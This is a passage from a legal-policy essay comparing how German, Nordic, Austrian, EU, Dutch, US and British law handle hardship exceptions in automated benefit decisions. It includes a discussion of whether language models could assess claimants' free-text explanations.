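Lawyers also disagree about whether a program may decide cases in which the law formally grants discretion but only one decision would be lawful. Ludwigs and Velling would allow this when a general reason, such as an administrative guideline, rules out every other decision, but not when the facts of the individual case do. An agency could get around this restriction by issuing a guideline that settles every case in advance and then declaring that no discretion remains. In a common-law country, that would risk fettering the agency's discretion. The German scholars Martini and Nink, whom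 Ludwigs and Velling cite, offer a partial answer by arguing that the authority must check each case for unusual features even where a law intends one usual result.

Section 35a does not apply to taxes or social benefits, where authorities may automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This test suits hardship clauses much better because it depends on the person's situation, not on whether the statute contains an exception. A program could decide nearly every rent benefit claim, but Anna's funeral bill would be a reason to hand hers to an official.

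However, someone has to tell the authority about the bill, and German tax law provides a way to do so. The tax return has a designated field for information that taxpayers believe an official should consider, and filling it in takes the return out of fully automated processing. The federal chamber of tax advisers had asked for such a field. According to Steuerberaterkammer Köln, the advisers' chamber in Cologne, it lets taxpayers have a person examine the return. Taxpayers do not have to prove that their case is exceptional or know which legal exception might apply.

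A benefits agency could probably staff something similar. If the Dutch agency had included a free-text field in its 2025 application form and 3% of the 1.2 million applicants had used it, officials would have had 36,000 entries to handle. At 15 minutes each, the work would have taken 9,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. But only people who fill in a form could use the field. An existing claimant whose benefit stops because of new bank data would need the same opportunity when the agency announces the decision.

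### Finnish and Danish approaches

Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority decide a matter automatically if the authority has assessed in advance that nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must have written the processing rules in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data. Unless the decision grants what the person asked for, the person must be able to request a free review, which a program may not decide.

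Partial automation would have suited the Australian cancellations. An official could have decided whether to cancel Dean's payment, and the computer could then have carried out the decision. The Finnish rule has a weakness when applied to hardship clauses, because the authority decides beforehand which circumstances need individual attention and cannot list the ones it doesn't foresee.

Denmark has tried to reduce the need for judgment. Since July 2018, ministries have had to draft bills so that authorities can administer them digitally. One of the seven drafting principles is that legislation should make automated case processing possible, so drafters should prefer objective criteria to discretion where that makes sense. The policy allows for professional judgment in fields that need it. With objective criteria, a family can predict what it will receive, and an official cannot reduce a grant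 out of prejudice.

However, objective criteria leave out facts that matter to some people, as the Dutch definition of a partner did. A legislature that chooses such criteria so that decisions can be automated will cause more hardship and remove the discretion officials could have used to correct it.

The German restriction can push lawmakers the same way. A ministry that wants to automate a procedure in which the law gives officials discretion can keep the officials or propose deleting the discretion, and deleting it is cheaper. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a bill to reduce bureaucracy, leaves section 35a unchanged but cites the government's goal of drafting legal rules that make automation possible.

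Adding detailed exceptions to the statute does not easily solve the problem. Van Heukelom-Verhage and van Tienen (2019), in *Maatwerk met de Awb*, quote a warning from the Dutch Council of State about a vicious circle. Citizens and politicians ask for rules that fit individual situations, so legislators write finer rules. These are harder to administer, and agencies with many cases automate them. Automation requires standardisation, which again leaves less room for individual situations. The Council recommended that a human reconsider automated decisions when people object to them.

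### Austria's proposal to automate discretion

Austrian law currently requires a human to approve every written decision under the general procedure act, even when a machine produces them in large numbers. A ministerial draft of March 2026, followed by a government bill in May, would drop this requirement for certain matters. The highest competent authority would list these matters in a regulation, and they would have to be suitable for automation given the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology.

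According to the Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen* (explanatory notes) to the draft, discretion does not in itself rule out automation. An authority could automate a discretionary decision particularly if it can settle in advance, by regulation or decree, how it will use its discretion. For simply structured decisions, it could work out the typical cases beforehand and program those.

This comes close to the policy that the House of Lords allowed in *British Oxygen*, provided that people can still get a hearing. The Austrian draft gives them two opportunities. They could refuse automation at the start of the procedure and have a human decide, or they could lodge an objection after an automated decision, which would set it aside and guarantee a human one. The second opportunity is more useful because most people do not know at the start that anything will go wrong.

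The draft also contained an own-motion power, in two versions. In the first, the authority could cancel or change an unlawful automated decision within six months, which would cover Bram's wrongful refusal but not Anna's lawful one. In the second, the authority would have only three months, but the decision would not have to be unlawful, so it could reopen Anna's case too. Either period is short for a systemic error. An authority that discovered a fault after 27 months, as in Australia, could use the six-month power only for decisions made in the last six of those months.

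The government bill published by Österreichisches Parlament requires continuing checks that automated decisions are lawful and that the authority can use its own-motion power effectively. Authorities would also have to publish which matters they decide automatically. Klagsverband (2026), an association that supports victims of discrimination, wanted the March draft to set how often the checks take place and to require tests for discrimination against particular groups. epicenter.works, a digital rights organisation, objects that the bill leaves the choice of matters to regulations and excludes no sensitive fields by statute. This objection is serious for discretionary decisions, because the authority that wants to save staff time would also decide whether its own discretion is simple enough to program.

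### Oversight and explanation in EU and British law

These national rules operate within EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A national law may permit such decisions if it lays down suitable safeguards. Dutch law, for example, permits them when an authority needs them for a public task and they are not based on profiling.

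Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention and a chance to express one's view and contest the decision when a company relies on a contract or on consent. It does not list these rights for decisions that a national law permits, which include most automated decisions by public authorities. But in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice said that the safeguards in national law must include them.

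*SCHUFA* concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, article 22 would probably still apply to a benefits agency that stops payments whenever a risk score is high, even if an official confirms each stop.

A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of February 2025, deals with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. Such an explanation would help Bram a great deal. If the agency told him that he would have qualified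 with €20,000 in savings, he would see at once that it had counted his sister's half of the account. It would not help Anna, who already knows that she needed €50 less to qualify. Human intervention under article 22 would not be enough for her either, because the official could pay her only if the benefit law gave them the power to do so.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that authorities use to judge entitlement to essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the output. The experiments on oversight give reason to doubt that this duty will be enough by itself. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Both articles were originally due to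 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in benefits.

The act's scope matters more than its timetable, because the act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as an asset test or Robodebt's income averaging. Article 14 would therefore not have required a human to oversee the averaging, and article 86 would not help Bram if ordinary code had miscounted his account.

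The United Kingdom loosened its version of article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer if they inform the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, so it would still count as automated if a clerk approved the result without considering it. But the person has to request human intervention, and many people who lose a benefit never do.

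Australia is planning a general framework for automated decisions in response to the Robodebt royal commission, and its Attorney-General's Department began consulting on it in November 2024. To prevent a repeat of the benefit cancellations, the framework would have to require agencies to re-examine a program whenever the underlying statute changes.

### Who recognises an exceptional case

Most of these systems rely on a program to decide routine cases and an official to decide exceptional ones. This works only if someone can identify the exceptional cases before a decision does harm.

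German law gives the authority part of this responsibility. When it uses automatic systems, it must consider facts a person has stated that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would not have established. If the statement is relevant enough, the case goes to an official. Yet the same act lets authorities issue automated decisions without first hearing the person. Ludwigs and Velling think the duty to consider individual facts answers the concern about the lack of a hearing. It does for people who have already stated those facts, but someone like Anna would learn at a hearing that the authority was about to refuse her and that the funeral was relevant to her case.

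The program can also select cases for officials without understanding them. Ludwigs and Velling mention that authorities routinely send some categories of case to a human, such as applications they are about to reject. Favourable decisions can then remain automatic. Routine referral protects people who would not have asked for help, and it puts human review where a mistake would do the most harm.

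The possible triggers would work differently for Anna and Bram.

| What sends the case to an official | Anna (€50 over the limit because of a funeral) | Bram (joint account counted in full) |
|---|---|---|
| A free-text field on the application | Works if she realises beforehand that the funeral matters | Unlikely to work, since he expects a correct count |
| Refusing automation at the start | Works only if she expects trouble | Works only if he expects trouble |
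| An objection after the decision | Works if she believes an exception is possible | Works if the letter reveals the miscount |
| A balance within €500 of the limit | Finds her | Misses him, because the program sees €40,000 |
| Any refusal | Finds her, but the official must ask about the money | Finds him, and the official may see his sister's name |

A program that looks for borderline cases misses Bram's because it relies on the same wrong figure that caused his problem. Van Heukelom-Verhage and van Tienen give a real example, again from the Council of State. For a long time, Dutch drivers with a bicycle rack on the car received speeding fines because the system classified the car as towing a trailer, which has a lower speed limit. The program could not distinguish these cases from ordinary offences by cars with trailers. The drivers knew the classification was wrong, and an official could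 have seen the error by looking at a photograph.

Refusal is therefore the most reliable trigger in the table for sending a decision to an official, but it also takes the most staff time. If 5% of the Dutch agency's 27 million decisions were refusals, officials would have 1.35 million to examine, or 500 a year for each of the 2,700 employees, many of whom do other work. The agency could require officials to examine only the refusals that cost a household more than a certain amount, plus a random sample of the rest. The requirement would also have to cover repayment demands, which can do as much damage as refusals.

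### The Dutch program that decided hardship requests

An agency that has difficulty finding exceptional cases may be tempted to let the computer decide them as well. A Dutch agency did this in student finance, and its practice came before a court. Groothuis (2006) describes the case in *De elektronische overheid twee jaar na de inwerkingtreding van de Wet elektronisch bestuurlijk verkeer*.

The agency had a policy for applying the hardship clause on parents' income. A student qualified if they could not reasonably be expected to go to court to enforce their parents' duty of maintenance. Programmers had put this policy into the agency's expert system, which applied stored legal rules to the data in each case and also decided the hardship requests. If a student described personal circumstances that the system could not process, those circumstances did not affect the decision.

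On 5 October 1990 the appeals tribunal for student finance ruled that the agency had breached its duty to prepare decisions carefully, because it had not looked into the special circumstances of the individual case. The reasoning concerned what the agency had ignored, so it leaves open whether a program that took everything into account could lawfully make the decision.

Groothuis thought that computers could not make such decisions, at least with the technology of 2006. A program can apply a fixed rule to the facts entered, but a human also reinterprets the rule in light of those facts. An official who hears that Anna owes an undertaker money for a funeral may conclude that the asset limit was not meant to count that money. The old expert system could not do this, because its programmers had settled the meaning of every rule before Anna applied.

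Coding more exceptions would still produce hard outcomes, because each exception is itself a general rule. If the agency programs an exception for tenants who pay for a funeral within a week of 1 January, Anna gets her benefit, but a tenant who pays on 12 January does not. Neither does a tenant whose savings include a deposit he is about to return to a lodger.

This is a good reason to keep the hardship clause, but an agency can still use coded exceptions alongside it. If the agency's records show that a known kind of hardship applies, a program can grant relief to everyone affected, including people who would never have asked. The mistake in student finance was to treat the list of coded exceptions as complete. A program that granted those exceptions and sent all other requests to an official would have avoided it.

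Automation can still cause problems when an official makes the decision. Groothuis found that in the rent subsidy scheme, officials made hardship decisions by hand, but the computer still generated the written reasons from standard blocks of text, which left out what the officials had considered.

### Language models that read free text

Language models weaken part of Groothuis's argument, because they can read an applicant's own account and relate it to the purpose of a rule. Busche (2023), in *Verwaltungsautomation 2.0*, argues that German authorities may in principle automate decisions that leave them some choice, and that automation becomes unlawful only when special circumstances of the individual case may need attention. He thought the technology of the time could not exercise discretion in individual cases, but saw signs that language models could change this. Models have improved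 greatly since then, and today's could understand Anna's explanation even if no programmer had planned for funerals.

To apply a hardship clause, a decision-maker has to read the explanation correctly and also judge how unfair the result is. Dutch courts disagreed on the standard for unfairness even for a claim filed one day late. An official who applies a strict standard affects only the applicants whose cases they handle, but a model that applied it would affect every applicant in the country. This uniformity also makes a model much easier to test than a whole department of officials, because an agency can run it on a thousand old files before using it and check whether it treats similar people alike.

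Legal responsibility is harder to arrange. Austria's constitutional court accepted computer-made decisions in 1987, provided that the authority has a determining influence on how they are made. According to the explanatory notes to the 2026 draft, rule-based programs easily meet this condition, because the head of an authority can approve the rules, and thereby every result, in advance, but systems that learn from data do not readily meet it. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, insists that a human must bear final responsibility, and criticises the draft for attributing decisions only to "the authority".

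epicenter.works accepts fully automated decisions in clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow rules, but argues that the bill does not take enough account of how differently language models work. In its statement on the draft, epicenter.works lists invented content, a lack of traceability and systematic bias as inherent risks. The lack of traceability is especially awkward for a hardship decision. A model can write a sympathetic and well-organised letter of reasons, which would be an improvement on the standard blocks of text, but the letter may not describe what actually produced the refusal.

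The Austrian notes describe much more modest public uses. The cities of Linz and Vienna run chatbots that mainly answer questions. The draft would also let chatbots take applications and give procedural guidance, and the authority would have to store the conversation and make it available to the applicant. The bar fears that people will mistake this guidance for legal advice. But a stored conversation could be valuable in hardship cases, because a chatbot could ask Anna whether anything unusual explains her savings, and her answer would be on file before anyone decided.

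An agency that wanted to go further could let a model grant exceptions but never refuse them. Suppose 1,000 people request an exception and 400 deserve one. The model approves 350 requests, 320 correctly and 30 wrongly. If it also refused the other 650, it would wrongly refuse 80 people. If officials decide those 650 instead, the 80 still have a chance, and the officials have about a third fewer requests to review. The Finnish requirement that people write the rules in advance would forbid even this, and so would Germany's section 35a unless a more specific statute allowed it.

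The officials would also know that the model had not approved any of the files sent to them, which could make them stricter. The agency could mix in some of the requests it had approved without marking them. Officials would then have to judge each file on its merits, and their decisions on the approved requests would show how often the model was too generous.

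## Open clauses, listed exceptions and powers over whole groups

The form of an exception partly determines who has to recognise an exceptional case. Legislators can write an open hardship clause that leaves each case to an official, or list the exceptions in advance with criteria that a program can check. They can let a minister grant relief to a whole group, or put a proportionality duty into general administrative law so that it covers every statute. They can also soften the basic rule so that fewer people need an exception.

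| Form | Who decides | Can a program apply it? | Whom it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open clause | An official, case by case | No, but it can pass likely cases to an official | People who never ask, or who meet a strict official | Staff time and litigation |
| List of exceptions | The legislature, in advance | Yes, if a register holds the facts | People in a situation that nobody listed | Long waits for each addition |
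| Minister's power over groups | A minister | Usually, once the minister has defined the group | People whose problem is unique or unknown to the minister | Little control by courts |
| General proportionality duty | Every authority, then the courts | Only for the ordinary cases | People whose circumstances the authority does not know | Training, staff and less predictable results |
| Softer basic rule | The legislature | Yes | People just beyond the new limit | Money for some people who did not need help |

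A Dutch act on benefit improvements combines several of these forms. The lower house passed it on 27 November 2025, according to the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The upper house (Eerste Kamer) then accepted it without debate or a vote.

### Why the Dutch government listed three groups

Dutch benefits depend on the income and savings of the claimant and any partner. A parent whose partner is absent may therefore lose the single-parent supplement, and may lose childcare benefit because both partners normally have to work. In the act's explanatory memorandum, published by the Tweede Kamer, the government put the difference at several thousand euros a year in some cases.

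The government considered an open exception for anyone whose partner contributed neither money nor care. It rejected this because officials would have to investigate each family, which it called unworkable, at least in the short term, for an agency that handles cases in bulk. It did not want the agency to examine whether two people were in a relationship or how often they supported each other. Instead, it listed three situations in which a partner almost certainly cannot contribute.

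Recognised refugees whose spouse is not registered in the Netherlands get the exception automatically, because the agency can identify them in the population register. The exception ends when the spouse arrives. The government had considered requiring an application for family reunification, but the immigration service takes about a year and a half on average to start processing one. Some refugees also cannot complete the application within the three months allowed.

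People whose partner is in prison have to apply, because the prison service does not share its data with the benefits agency. The government is looking into a data link that would make this exception automatic too. The partner must be detained for more than three months, so a parent whose partner spends eleven weeks in custody gets nothing extra.

People whose partner is missing also have to apply, and an official judges whether the disappearance is plausible. No register records disappearances reliably, and a missing person may stay registered at home for a long time. The government decided against requiring a police report or any other fixed proof, because disappearances differ too much. It expected very few such cases, so it thought the agency could assess each one individually.

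That last exception weakens the argument against an open clause. If officials can judge whether someone has disappeared, they can presumably judge whether a partner abroad sends money home. The difficulty is the number of cases. If 1% of the agency's six million households asked for an inquiry and each one took four hours, the work would take 240,000 hours, or about 150 full-time employees in an agency of some 2,700. That would be expensive but possible. If 5% asked, the inquiries would need 750 employees, more than a quarter of the agency's current staff, which would change the nature of the agency.

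The list also leaves inquiries into individual cases to the municipalities. A claimant who is not a refugee but whose partner lives abroad has to ask the municipality for extra social assistance. The government wanted to spare the three listed groups this route because municipalities treat similar people differently and in principle help only those near the subsistence level. Claimants who are not on the list still face both problems.

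Listed exceptions can also be too generous. A prisoner's partner at home counts as single even if the prisoner has savings or income from property. The government accepted this because it expected such cases to be rare. Checking every prisoner's finances would probably cost more than it saved.

Delay is a more serious weakness. The National Ombudsman had raised the problem by April 2021, but the government planned for the exceptions to start on 1 January 2026, without back payments. A parent who lost €3,000 a year from 2021 to 2025 would have lost €15,000, less anything the municipality paid.

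### The hardship exceptions in Medicaid

The United States is introducing a list of hardships on a much larger scale. Under the budget act of 2025, states must require many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, starting by January 2027 unless the federal government grants a state more time. The act exempts some people altogether, including parents of younger children and medically frail people. States may also excuse others for a month because of short-term hardship.

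The act lists the hardships that count, including a stay in hospital or a nursing home and having to travel far from home for an extended period to treat a serious illness, either the person's own or a dependant's. States can also excuse people who live in a county with a declared disaster or high unemployment. The unemployment threshold is 8% or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower, so at a national rate of 4% it would be 6%.

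For disasters and unemployment, the state can excuse everyone in the county without a request because it knows where they live, but patients and travellers have to ask. This resembles the Dutch distinction between refugees and prisoners' partners, though the reason for requiring a request is weaker for hospital patients. Medicaid pays many of their hospital bills, so the state will often learn of the stay from its own records, even if the bill arrives late. People ill enough to be in hospital also find it hard to fill in a form.

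A state may decide not to offer these hardship exceptions, so people with the same illness could keep or lose their insurance depending on where they live. The list also does not cover someone who misses the 80 hours because of a funeral or a broken-down car. An open clause could cover them, but officials would then have to judge excuses from very many people every month.

### When ministers can relieve a group

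De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek advised that the existing hardship clause in the Dutch benefits act applies only to situations that the legislature did not foresee or intend, so ministers could not use it for absent partners. In the 2025 memorandum, the government said that the legislature had knowingly accepted the consequences for these families, and described the new exceptions as a fresh policy choice, not the correction of an unforeseen effect.

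Parliament could drop this condition and make the power depend on how severe and unnecessary the harm is. But a minister could then undo a deliberate choice by parliament, such as an asset limit. A time limit would reduce that risk. If relief for a group lapsed after a year unless parliament put it into the statute, the minister could stop the harm quickly and parliament would keep the final decision.

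The 2025 act contains a narrower group power of this kind. When another authority changes a decision retroactively, for instance by withdrawing a residence permit, the benefits agency has to reclaim everything it paid while the permit appeared valid. The claimant's partner can lose benefits as well. The government may now designate types of retroactive changes that no longer affect benefits for the period before the agency learned of them. It intends this exception for people who could not reasonably have known that they had no right to the money. A program can apply such a rule to everyone affected without a request from them.

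### Changing the rule instead of adding an exception

The act moves the deadline for claiming the rent benefit, the healthcare benefit and the child budget from 1 September to the end of the year. This is its simplest provision and may help the most people. Under the new deadline, the retired man who applied on 2 September 2020 would have been almost four months early and would not have needed a hardship clause or two court cases.

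According to the Tweede Kamer memorandum, the agency had been receiving 1,000 to 1,200 late applications between September and December each year. These came on paper or through tax advisers because the online portal did not accept them. Other people presumably gave up when they found the portal closed. Many people wait for their income tax assessment before claiming because they fear having to repay money, and most assessments arrive in the summer. The old deadline therefore disadvantaged people who were trying to be careful.

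The act also abolishes interest on repayments and ends fines for citizens whose mistakes were neither intentional nor grossly negligent. None of these changes requires anyone to recognise an exceptional case. The new deadline is still a fixed cutoff, so a person who claims on 2 January is late. The government kept a shorter time limit for childcare benefit, partly because of past fraud.

Parliament could soften the asset limit that excluded Anna in a similar way. If the rent benefit fell by one euro for every euro of savings above €30,000, her extra €50 would cost her €50 instead of €3,600. The program would need one more line of arithmetic, and no official would have to consider the funeral. But the state would also pay part of the benefit to other tenants with savings up to €33,600, including those who were saving for a car. This could cost more or less than an exception, depending on how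 many tenants have savings in that range.

Softening a rule can also make it simpler. A bill that the government sent to the Tweede Kamer in 2026 would delete the partner rule for blended families, apparently the one under which the Amsterdam woman's father counted as her partner. In its advice, published in Staatscourant (2026), the Council of State asked the government to explain how the change fitted with the general tax act, and to amend that act too if necessary.

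### Two English rulings on Universal Credit

If the law has no usable exception, a claimant may have to persuade a court that the rule itself is unlawful. Two English cases about Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, had opposite results. The system assesses claimants monthly and counts the wages they received that month, mostly using data that employers send to the tax authority.

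In *Johnson* (2020), four single mothers received their monthly salary around the end of the month. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them early, and the program counted two salaries in one month and none in another. This made their income erratic and also cost them money. Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month, may keep the first £200 without losing benefit, and loses 63 pence of benefit for every pound above that. If one salary is counted in each month, her benefit falls by £1,008 over two months. If both are counted in the same month, it falls by £1,134, which is £126 more, because she can use the £200 allowance only once.

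The Court of Appeal held that the regulations did require this calculation, but that the government had acted irrationally by not making an exception. The problem was specific and predictable, and it arose from a coincidence of dates that served no purpose of the scheme. The need to change an automated system was not a good enough reason to leave the problem unfixed. The government then amended the regulations so that officials could count one of the salaries in a different month.

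*Pantellerisco* (2021) concerned a single mother whose employer paid her every four weeks. Universal Credit caps total benefits but exempts people who earn the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. The program converts that threshold to a monthly sum. Sixteen hours a week is about 69 hours in an average month, but a four-weekly wage covers only 64. So although she worked enough hours, her monthly earnings were too low in 11 months out of 12. In the remaining month, she received two wages and easily passed the test.

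The High Court had ruled in her favour, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that the government could rationally choose a test simple enough to automate and accept some harsh results. It treated *Johnson* as an unusual case that did not create a general duty to repair every anomaly.

The distinction is defensible as law, because English judges set aside such policy choices only in extreme cases, but it is less convincing as a guide to designing benefits. In both cases, the harm came from matching pay dates to months, it recurred, and the pattern was visible in the employers' data. A legislator who wants courts to correct such faults more often has to give them a test that is easier to meet than irrationality.

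### A proportionality duty for every statute

The Dutch government's *Consultatieversie Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, the consultation version of a bill on general administrative law published on Internetconsultatie, would require authorities to avoid disproportionate results even when an act of parliament dictates the outcome. Judges could set a provision aside in an individual case if its harsh effect was unnecessary for the purpose of the act, even if parliament had explicitly considered the situation.

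Under the draft, the Council of State would also have had to ask in the retired man's case what the state gained by refusing a claim that was one day late. The government concedes that one can argue that the draft conflicts with the constitutional ban on judging acts of parliament. It answers that judges would assess how an authority applied the act, not the act itself or its purpose.

Under the draft, agencies could keep automating ordinary decisions. They would have to weigh special circumstances they knew about, usually from the application form or an objection. If someone objected, an official could not just rerun the program. But the draft does not require agencies to search for exceptional cases, so the duty would not help people who say nothing. The draft also does not let officials raise amounts fixed in a statute, although they could disregard a calculation rule that produced a disproportionate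 result. Anna could argue that the reference date for savings is such a rule, but she might lose.

Other parts of the draft are more useful to Bram. For up to five years after the decision, he could demand that the authority correct an obvious and easily repaired mistake. Authorities would also more often have to hear people before making financial decisions. At present they can usually skip the hearing because the state can pay the money back later. The government now admits that this reasoning failed in the childcare benefit affair, where some parents could no longer pay for childcare once their advances stopped.

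Under the draft, when a rule goes wrong repeatedly, the authority should ask for it to be changed and could depart from it in the meantime. This would let the authority protect a whole group without waiting for a minister's formal policy rule. But the government warns that general administrative law cannot be a safety net for statutes that are badly thought out or too strict.

The bill's future is uncertain. In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Heerma (2026) told parliament on 23 June that agencies' feasibility reviews and other advice had given reason to revise important parts of it. The government will introduce it in phases and take more account of what the agencies can manage. Heerma did not say which parts will change or give a date.

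### The enforcement bill and the word "may"

Social security reform has gone further. On 2 July 2026 the lower house passed the enforcement bill that Don Ceder had debated and sent it to the upper house. The bill codifies the more generous reading of "urgent reasons" and lets agencies respond to a breach with a warning instead of a fine.

Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2026) records that Ceder withdrew his amendment, which would have required agencies to check large recoveries on their own initiative. The Tweede Kamer instead adopted a motion on monitoring how willing agencies are to make such checks. Agencies can still let the computer send a large demand unless the person invokes urgent reasons.

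The government's text also barred agencies from fining people who reported their own mistakes in time, but members amended it to say that agencies "may" refrain. The amendment's sponsor wanted to allow fines in exceptional cases, for example when someone had knowingly hidden income for years and reported it only after the damage was large. The word "may" therefore lets officials impose a penalty here, whereas in Australia the change from "must" to "may" let them spare people one. Legislators can avoid this ambiguity by stating whether officials may be more lenient or stricter than the rule.

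Under a second successful amendment, the agency should as a rule impose no sanction if a person shows that they plausibly made a mistake. This helps more than a bare "may", because the official needs a reason to punish rather than a reason to be lenient. But the house rejected a proposal to allow recovery of a payment only if the person could sufficiently understand that it was wrong.

### Objections from cost and equality

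The Dutch drafting instructions give practical reasons for using hardship clauses sparingly. According to Staatscourant, the clauses often provoke disputes and can attract many applications, very few of which deserve to succeed. Everyone whose application fails can then go to court. Drafters who include a clause must show, among other things, that they expect unforeseen situations, that discretion elsewhere in the statute would not be enough, and that exceptions would not unacceptably harm third parties.

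Hardship clauses also raise an objection of principle, because they let an official reach a result that the legislature did not foresee and may not have wanted. The instructions therefore tell drafters to look for other kinds of flexibility first.

The practical objections are strongest against a clause that lets anyone ask for leniency without criteria for who should get it. They are weaker where the alternative also produces disputes. The retired man had no usable clause and still litigated at two levels, and the four mothers in *Johnson* had to challenge the regulations. Few successful applications may also mean that the test is too strict, as it was under the old reading of "urgent reasons".

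The cost also depends on the agency's procedures. Internetconsultatie cites agencies that already apply the proportionality principle broadly, and their experience suggests that they do not need an extra assessment in every file. But the agencies most willing to try this may be those that find it easiest, so their experience does not settle the matter. The feasibility reviews that led the minister to revise the bill suggest that other agencies expect more difficulty.

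Equality is a harder problem. The government replies that a case deserving an exception is by definition not a standard case, so treating it differently is not unequal treatment. This reasoning justifies giving the benefit to Anna and not to an ordinary tenant, but it doesn't justify refusing another tenant who also had to pay for a funeral but met a stricter official. For such cases, the draft proposes that authorities record earlier exceptions and consult the record when similar cases arise.

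In *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues reviewed some twenty Dutch reports that followed the childcare benefits affair. The reports call for more room to depart from rules, but they also find that professionals often don't use the room they already have. Complicated rules make them unsure, managers press for output, and some organisations fear inequality and arbitrariness. Several agencies now let staff discuss troubling files together, so that an exception does not depend on one person's willingness to make it.

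Strict rules do not guarantee equality either. The Dutch list treats a refugee who married before fleeing differently from one who married afterwards, even if neither spouse can contribute anything. Both lines are public and the same for everyone, which is an advantage over an official's unexplained preference. An amendment to the enforcement bill is meant to give discretion some of that advantage by requiring the government to publish data every two years showing whether agencies treat like cases alike. To be useful, the data will have to describe the people involved as well as count the fines, since two agencies can issue fines at the same rate but punish different kinds of people.

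### What a legislator has to decide

If parliament wanted to add a hardship clause to the asset limit in the rent benefit, it would first have to choose what triggers a review by an official. The trigger could be a request, savings less than €500 above the limit, or a loss of more than €1,000 a year. The official would still decide the case and could refuse.

The clause would also need a defined scope. To help Anna, it must cover refused benefits as well as debts, and foreseen situations as well as unforeseen ones. The test could be whether refusing the benefit serves the purpose of the limit, and the clause could allow departures only in the claimant's favour. It should state whether the agency may relieve a group and reopen old decisions, because after a systemic error most of those affected will have missed the deadline to object.

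A duty to review cases on the agency's own initiative must specify which cases it covers, or the agency will say that it cannot examine every file. Ceder's threshold of three months' benefit did this. Parliament could also require the agency to write to everyone whose assets exceed the limit by less than €500. Where the agency's own records already prove hardship, it should grant relief without waiting for a reply.

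These choices determine how many officials are needed, so parliament should see a staffing estimate before it votes. If 20,000 tenants a year exceed the limit and the exception covers only the 5% who are within €500 of it, officials have 1,000 cases to review. At two hours each, that is little more than one full-time job. If all 20,000 were invited to apply, the work could take twenty times as many hours. The estimate should include objections and court cases, and the government should revise it once requests come in.

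The duty to give reasons should apply to refusals as well as exceptions. Under the Dutch draft on general administrative law, an authority that departs from the rule must explain why, and one that refuses to do so must explain why the person's circumstances were not enough. A refusal that only repeats Anna's balance and the limit would not meet this requirement, because she has never disputed either figure. The official would have to explain why money owed to an undertaker should count as savings.

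The agency must also record these reasons in a comparable form, so that someone could find all the funeral cases in an afternoon. Parliament could require yearly figures on requests, exceptions, refusals and waiting times, broken down by agency or region.

The statute should also specify who can suspend a rule or a program. Aarrass and colleagues describe proposals to let agencies show the government a "red card", or hand back a task, when a law has disproportionate effects. An agency may hesitate to use this power against the ministry that funds it, so parliament could give an independent supervisor the same power. For the asset limit, the agency could keep paying existing claimants and hold back new refusals and repayment demands for a fixed period, such as three months. The supervisor would have to publish its reasons for any extension.
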